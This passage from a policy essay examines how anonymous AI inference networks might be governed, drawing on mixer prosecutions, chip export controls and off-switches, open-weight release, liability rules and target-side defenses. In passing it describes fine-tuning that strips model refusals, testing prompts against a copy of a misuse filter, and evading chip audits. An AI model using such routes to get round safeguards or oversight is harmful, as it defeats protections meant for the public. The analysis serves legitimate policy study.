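Alexey Pertsev, a Tornado Cash developer living in the Netherlands, was the first to face trial. Dutch police arrested him two days after the sanctions. In May 2024, a court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It rejected the argument that he couldn't be responsible for software that ran by itself, reasoning that he and his colleagues had designed it to conceal the origin of money and had released it without anything to stop criminals from using it. Pertsev appealed.

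Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors argued that he had profited from the service while knowing that criminals used it, and that he and his colleagues still controlled the website through which most people reached its smart contracts. His lawyers replied that he couldn't stop anyone from using the contracts. In August, the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict. In March 2026, prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges and proposed October. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the conviction.

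Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app, was less autonomous because its mixing feature relied on a server that grouped customers to combine their payments into one transaction. Customers kept their own keys, so the company never held their money. In April 2024, American authorities arrested its founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, and the seizure of its servers stopped the mixing. The defense later learned that officials at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, had told prosecutors before the arrests that an app that didn't hold customers' money probably didn't count as a money transmitter. Both founders nevertheless pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In November 2025, Rodriguez received a five-year prison sentence and Hill a four-year one. A month later, President Trump said he would look into pardoning Rodriguez.

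These cases deterred people who hadn't been charged. Within days of the Samourai arrests, the company that coordinated mixing for another bitcoin app, Wasabi, blocked American users, and it closed the service that June. The French company behind Phoenix, a payment app with no mixing feature, withdrew it from American app stores for about a year. But Wasabi's users could switch to coordinators that other people ran, and an anonymous group later released a copy of Samourai with its own coordinator.

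American policy has since become friendlier to developers. In August 2025, a senior Justice Department official promised that writing code without bad intent would not be treated as a crime. In October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposed rules as part of the administration's deregulation. One would have classified mixing as a money-laundering concern, and the other would have required financial firms to verify and report certain transfers to wallets whose owners hold their own keys.

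A promise by one administration does not bind the next, so developers have asked Congress for a statute. The CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, would protect developers who never control their users' money. It got 49 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate on September 15, 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. All Democrats and four Republicans voted against it. The bill expires on January 3, 2027, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it unlikely to pass before then. The legal risk of publishing a mixer in the United States is lower than in 2023, but without a statute it could rise again under a new administration.

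### How much of this carries over to inference

An anonymous inference network would probably respond to enforcement much as Tornado Cash did. It would keep running, but many law-abiding users would leave, which would weaken the anonymity of those who stayed. Companies that dealt with the network would cut ties, and some developers would decide the work wasn't worth the risk.

How much anonymity weakens when a network loses users depends on what an observer can do. If a network shrinks from 10,000 users to 2,800, the same fall as Tornado Cash's, the chance of guessing the sender of a single request rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,800. An observer who can link a user's requests gains less from the shrinkage. In the earlier example of an intersection attack, four linked requests singled out about one of 10,000 users. With 2,800 users, three requests leave fewer than three candidates, so the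 observer needs roughly one fewer request. Careless habits can hurt a network's anonymity much more than losing most of its users does.

Losing machines would hurt an inference network more than losing block builders hurt Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash transactions appeared in little more than 1 percent of Ethereum's blocks, so one builder with a tenth of the market had plenty of room for them. Running a model takes far more work, and an inference network that lost 89 percent of its machines would lose about 89 percent of its capacity. The remaining machines would be too slow or expensive for most customers but sufficient for a few attackers.

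A smart contract can't run a large model, because thousands of computers on the blockchain would have to repeat every calculation. It can hold deposits and pay machine owners, and this payment system might be as hard to switch off as Tornado Cash. But the model still has to run on a particular machine, whose owner can turn it off. A model host on an onion service would also share Silk Road's weaknesses, since it needs a server that stays in one place and someone to pay for it. However, a host can be replaced faster than a drug market, because anyone with the weights and suitable chips can offer the same model without needing sellers or customer ratings.

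The biggest difference between mixers and anonymous inference networks is that most mixer users eventually want to spend the money or turn it into dollars, which usually means going through an exchange. The public ledger shows that the money came from Tornado Cash, so the exchange can refuse it or ask for an explanation. Much of the sanctions' effect came from such refusals. Someone who gets an exploit from a model can use it immediately, without going through an exchange, and nothing about the exploit shows which network produced it. On an inference network, only the machine owners need to exchange their earnings for ordinary money.

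The ledger also allows a compromise for mixers that would be much harder for inference. *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance* (Buterin, Illum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that users prove their withdrawal comes from a set of deposits that excludes known stolen funds, without revealing which deposit is theirs. This works because investigators can often label stolen coins before they enter the pool. A prompt has no such history, so a network could screen it only by inspecting its contents.

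Investigators also have less time to trace a private inference request. They identified Sterlingov from payments he made ten years before his arrest, which were still recorded on the public ledger. A private request leaves no comparable public record, although the payment for it might.

American law also treats moving money differently from running a model. Storm and the founders of Samourai Wallet were convicted under a law on money transmission, which requires a license almost everywhere. Running a model for strangers requires no license in the United States, so the same charge could apply to a network's payment system but not to running the model.

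## Which points of control remain

Premise 5 is that no other point of control can replace identity checks, thresholds and monitoring. To be useful against an anonymous network, a control has to work without anyone knowing the user or reading the prompt, and across machines that belong to thousands of owners. The best candidates apply either before a request, when a factory ships a chip or a developer publishes weights, or after it, when an attacker tries to use the answer.

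### Where the chips are

The United States has restricted AI chip exports since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to some remote use without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from evading the restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

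Data centers now have a strong reason to find out where their customers are based, though they still would not be able to see a reseller's users.

Export controls also depend on knowing where chips go after the sale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving a chip's identity and location. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

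The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Under the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, exported chips would need a mechanism for detecting diversion within a year of enactment. Faisal reports that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, along with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Congress had not passed the package by December 5.

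Chipmakers have publicly disagreed with lawmakers about whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

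Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March might not require tracking signals, because periodic audits could be enough. An owner who knows the audit date in advance can move the chips back for that day. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's definition does list periodic audits as one option.

The strongest version of tracking relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. Cheating would require extracting the chip's key so that a device in Singapore could sign the number instead. Ansari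 cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Location checks don't show what a chip is doing or for whom. The owner of an eight-chip server in Germany could pass every check while using the server to answer anonymous requests from anywhere. The checks would still help a government find the machines that can run the best open models.

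Export controls also affect anonymous networks indirectly, because Chinese companies train the best open models. With fewer chips, those companies may release models that are weaker or come out later. The effect so far can't have been very large, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released it, though the gap might have been smaller without the controls.

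### What the chips will do

A chip could also enforce rules itself. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware measures by how close they were to use.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Possible effect on an anonymous network |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable | Fewer new data-center chips in some countries |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Large machines become easier to find |
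| Chip registry | Near-term | Officials can look up a machine's owner |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Officials learn how much work each machine does |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D | Officials can stop a machine |
| On-chip limits on connections between chips | Speculative | Almost none |

One design for an off-switch puts thousands of security circuits on each chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Every circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until its owner gets a new license. In a milder scheme, a chip with an expired license slows to 1 percent of its normal speed.

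Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of such on-chip controls. Developing them would take leading chip firms an estimated 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough machines would take about four more years. Even if work began now, the controls would not be widespread before 2032.

A counter on the chip couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones either. On an H100, it would record about two hours of work at peak speed for an attack that used 100 million tokens from a model like DeepSeek-V3, and the same for a batch of homework questions that used as many tokens. Ansari cites Puri's warning that limits low enough to block attacks with small models would also disrupt much academic and business use. An off-switch is more useful because the government could revoke the licenses of machine owners who join a network without a misuse filter, though it would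 first have to find out which machines had joined.

Limits on connections between chips would do even less. One proposal would cap traffic at 1 GB a second outside an approved group of chips, to hinder large training runs. The cap is 80 times the speed of a 100 Mbit/s home connection, so it wouldn't slow a model split between homes.

Hardware controls also leave out most consumer machines. ETO AGORA's version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in certain export control classes, which include data-center chips and a few of the fastest gaming cards. The bill applies only to chips that go abroad, so a gaming card sold in Ohio would need no tracking. Extending it to home computers would require hundreds of millions of people to accept a government license or location check on their own machines because of what a few might do.

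Chips already sold are another gap, since nobody can add a tamper-resistant circuit to a finished chip. Rahman finds that the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is often the best choice for secret training because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory. Those qualities also suit inference, and eighteen 80 GB A100s could hold the weights of Kimi K3.

This gap closes slowly, and it stays open for people who run open models on existing chips. If total computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, today's chips would make up about 2 percent of it after four years. They would then matter little for frontier training, but they could still run any open model that fits in their memory.

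### The release of weights

A developer can keep a model off all anonymous networks by keeping its weights private, unless someone steals them. This works no matter how well a network hides its users and their prompts, because the network can't run the model without the weights.

Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to publish model weights. A US export rule from January 2025 would have restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. A stricter American rule would have a limited effect on its own, because anonymous networks could use models from the Chinese company Moonshot, which are ahead of the best American open models. The rule would mostly harm American researchers and companies.

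Testing before release can identify models that are too dangerous to publish, but the tests have to cover what an attacker could turn the model into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned models still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its high-risk level. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. It can still miss abilities that appear after release, when people find better ways to fine-tune the model or let it use more compute, and by then nobody can recall the weights.

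Fine-tuning easily removes refusals, as the $200 experiment with Llama 2 showed. Tracking everyone who might do this isn't practical, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to a study that Ansari cites. Methods for making refusals tamper-resistant have often failed when other researchers attacked them with slightly different training settings.

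Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand, restored little of the missing knowledge.

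Relying on this result alone would be unwise. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes one H100 about half a day, so a well-funded attacker could go much further. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Larger models may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can't find security flaws is worse at fixing them. Even in biology, a vaccine researcher might lose some useful help.

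Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can refuse to distribute a dangerous one. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum. Blocking downloads mainly stops people who don't look hard for another copy. When Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB would take about 31 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s, which would inconvenience a hobbyist but wouldn't stop someone preparing an attack.

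### The people who keep a network running

A network still needs people and companies to run it, and the law could make them liable for harm it causes. A coordinator, such as Eigen Labs for Darkbloom, is the easiest to hold liable because it has an address and assets and chooses which models to offer. It can refuse models without safeguards, exclude machines that fail their checks, or require an attested filter, all without reading prompts.

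American law only partly settles when a coordinator would be liable. Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect a service whose model wrote the answer. In 2025, a federal judge let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. The case later settled and set no binding precedent. But the Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that offering a service to the general public, including terrorists, did not make a company liable for aiding an attack. A court might treat a general-purpose AI network the same way.

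A legislature could settle this with a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they take certain precautions. A coordinator might have to run an attested filter, record total use and be able to remove machines quickly. It could do all of this without learning who its users are. The filter would wrongly refuse some honest users, and small companies would have to pay for legal advice and audits. The safe harbor would not stop an attacker who tests prompts on their own copy of the filter, but the coordinator would no longer benefit from going without one.

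Companies that connect users to the network can also withdraw their services. Websites and app stores can remove the software that most people use to reach the network. Such removals accounted for much of the effect of the Tornado Cash sanctions. Token exchanges can refuse to convert machine owners' earnings into dollars. This refusal would hurt a business with expensive servers far more than a hobbyist whose desktop earns about $1.87 a day, and it wouldn't affect owners who spend their tokens on the network. Users who deal only in other cryptocurrencies would barely notice. Honest users would lose a convenient service and perhaps the value of their tokens.

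Node operators are the hardest group to write a liability rule for. If the rule requires knowledge of a crime, it won't cover operators whose trusted execution environments keep them from reading requests. If it makes operators liable for everything their machines produce, most hobbyists will leave, and the operators who stay will be those who can hide, live in another country or don't mind the risk. A more workable duty would be to join only networks that require a filter, since an operator can check that before joining.

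If no company runs the network, a government can turn only to the developers of its software and the owners of its machines. In most democracies it would struggle to punish developers for publishing a general-purpose program, and it would have to approach owners one at a time. Approaching owners might still work when they mean no harm. Many of the people running open Ollama servers may not realize that strangers can use them. Internet providers already pass on warnings about infected or badly configured computers, and a similar notice could persuade some owners to spend a few minutes setting a password. It wouldn't affect anyone who leaves a server open on purpose.

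### Defending the target

Controls at the target work the same way whether an attacker used an anonymous network, a laptop or no AI at all. Someone who tries to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon may need custom-made DNA. Many companies that make it compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer. Know-your-customer rules are much easier to apply here because customers must give a delivery address to receive a physical product.

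Screening still has serious gaps. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could evade screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A government can fix both problems more easily than it can read an anonymous user's prompts, since it can require all suppliers in its territory to screen orders. Legitimate laboratories would face some extra paperwork and delays. Machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory would need built-in screening.

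For cyberattacks, the equivalent is faster patching. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay before published fixes reached users. Mozilla could shorten that delay, and automatic updates shorten it further. Neither requires knowing where GLM-5.3 ran. Britain's cyber agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But a rushed update can break a working system, and some hospital and factory equipment can't be updated quickly or at all.

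Banks can interrupt fraud even when a model wrote a convincing scam message. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so both lose money when they miss a scam. Firms may also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Honest customers face delayed transfers and, probably, slightly higher charges.

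Premise 5 is therefore false for misuse that depends on a delivery, an unpatched computer or a bank transfer. It is much closer to true for harms that are complete as soon as the model answers, such as a fake nude image of a classmate. The only target in that case is the victim, who can do little except ask websites to take the picture down.

### What should replace or supplement compute governance

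Ansari wants governments to invest in hardware controls now, because the controls require the cooperation of the few companies that make advanced chips. China is working to end its dependence on those companies, and hardware takes years to develop. Ansari argues that the controls can withstand tampering by owners as long as tampering is expensive or leaves evidence. Even a state with a specialized laboratory couldn't economically alter thousands of chips one by one. This argument is persuasive for training, which needs thousands of chips, but much weaker for inference, where one altered server may be enough.

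Licensing also faces a serious political objection, because whoever issues the licenses could switch off another country's computers. Ansari doubts many governments would accept that. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Other reformers would focus more on controlling the release of models. Gomes, cited in Ansari's companion survey on inference, argues that restricting open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Governing hardware alone also seems insufficient, because a government that tracks every chip but lets developers publish any model would only know which machines can run dangerous ones.

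Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects compute-based AI governance entirely. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing," so a government that wanted to control it in general would have to control every distributed system in the world. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. Ansari considers Mueller's position the strongest skeptical one in the literature.

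Mueller is largely right about inference. Answering a question with a small model is ordinary computing on machines people own for other reasons, so a rule that covered it would cover nearly all computing. His argument is weaker for frontier training, because a government can inspect buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips without controlling every computer. That difference could shrink if training is spread over many sites, and Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

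Defenders of open weights worry more about who would hold the controls. They argue that open models let universities and small companies study and improve AI without a large company's permission. Private computation lets people ask about an illness, an abusive partner or a government without creating a record. Supporters of compute governance share some of these concerns. Sastry and colleagues warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and other researchers pointed out that countries with few data centers would have little say in how such controls work.

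Their best technical argument concerns *marginal risk*, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, older models and other tools. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. Since then, GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks have strengthened the case for restrictions on cybersecurity grounds. The argument is still strong for a model that only matches what others have published, but it is weak for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, which is the release a government would most want to stop.

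Other proposals would stop the most capable models from being created anywhere. The international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman used as a test case, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would monitor training runs down to 10^22. It suits anonymous inference unusually well, because a model that is never trained can't leak and has no users to monitor. It would also give defenders time to improve DNA screening and patching.

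But the ban comes too late for some models. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are already public, took more than three times the compute that the ban would allow. The agreement would also need China's participation and inspectors with access to both countries' data centers. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use but finds that many of the hardware tools best suited to verifying a treaty still need years of research. The ban would also burden people who do no harm more than any other proposal would, since everyone would give up the benefits of more capable models in medicine, science and ordinary work. Whether it is worth that loss depends mostly on how dangerous the next models would be, and only in small part on anonymous networks.

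The table compares the controls by how well they work against a network with each of the three properties.

| Control and who applies it | Machines scattered | Users anonymous | Content hidden | Cost to people who do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and location checks (governments, chipmakers) | Works for data-center chips, barely for home computers | Works | Works | Fewer chips in some countries; owners reveal locations |
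| Off-switches in chips (chipmakers, license issuers) | Works only for new chips, years from now | Works against owners | Works only if officials know which machines have joined | Owners depend on a license issuer |
| Withholding weights (developers, governments) | Works until someone publishes or steals them | Works | Works | Less research, competition and private use |
| Filtering training data (developers) | Works, mainly for biology | Works | Works | Less help for some researchers |
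| Removing models from hosting sites (the sites) | Weak, because copies spread | Works against casual users | Works | Some legitimate models disappear |
| Liability for coordinators (courts, legislatures) | Works if a company runs the network | Works | Needs a filter in protected hardware | False refusals, higher prices |
| Cutting off tokens (exchanges) | Works against owners who need dollars | Works against owners, weakly against users | Works | Tokens lose value |
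| Liability for node operators (courts, police) | Slow, one owner at a time | Works against owners | Weak if the law requires knowledge | Hobbyists stop contributing |
| DNA screening (synthesis companies) | Works | Works, because orders need an address | Works | Paperwork and delays |
| Faster patching (software makers, users) | Works | Works | Works | Occasional broken systems |
| Fraud controls (banks) | Works | Works | Works | Delayed payments |
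| International limits on training (governments) | Works for future models if countries comply | Works | Works | Everyone waits for better models |
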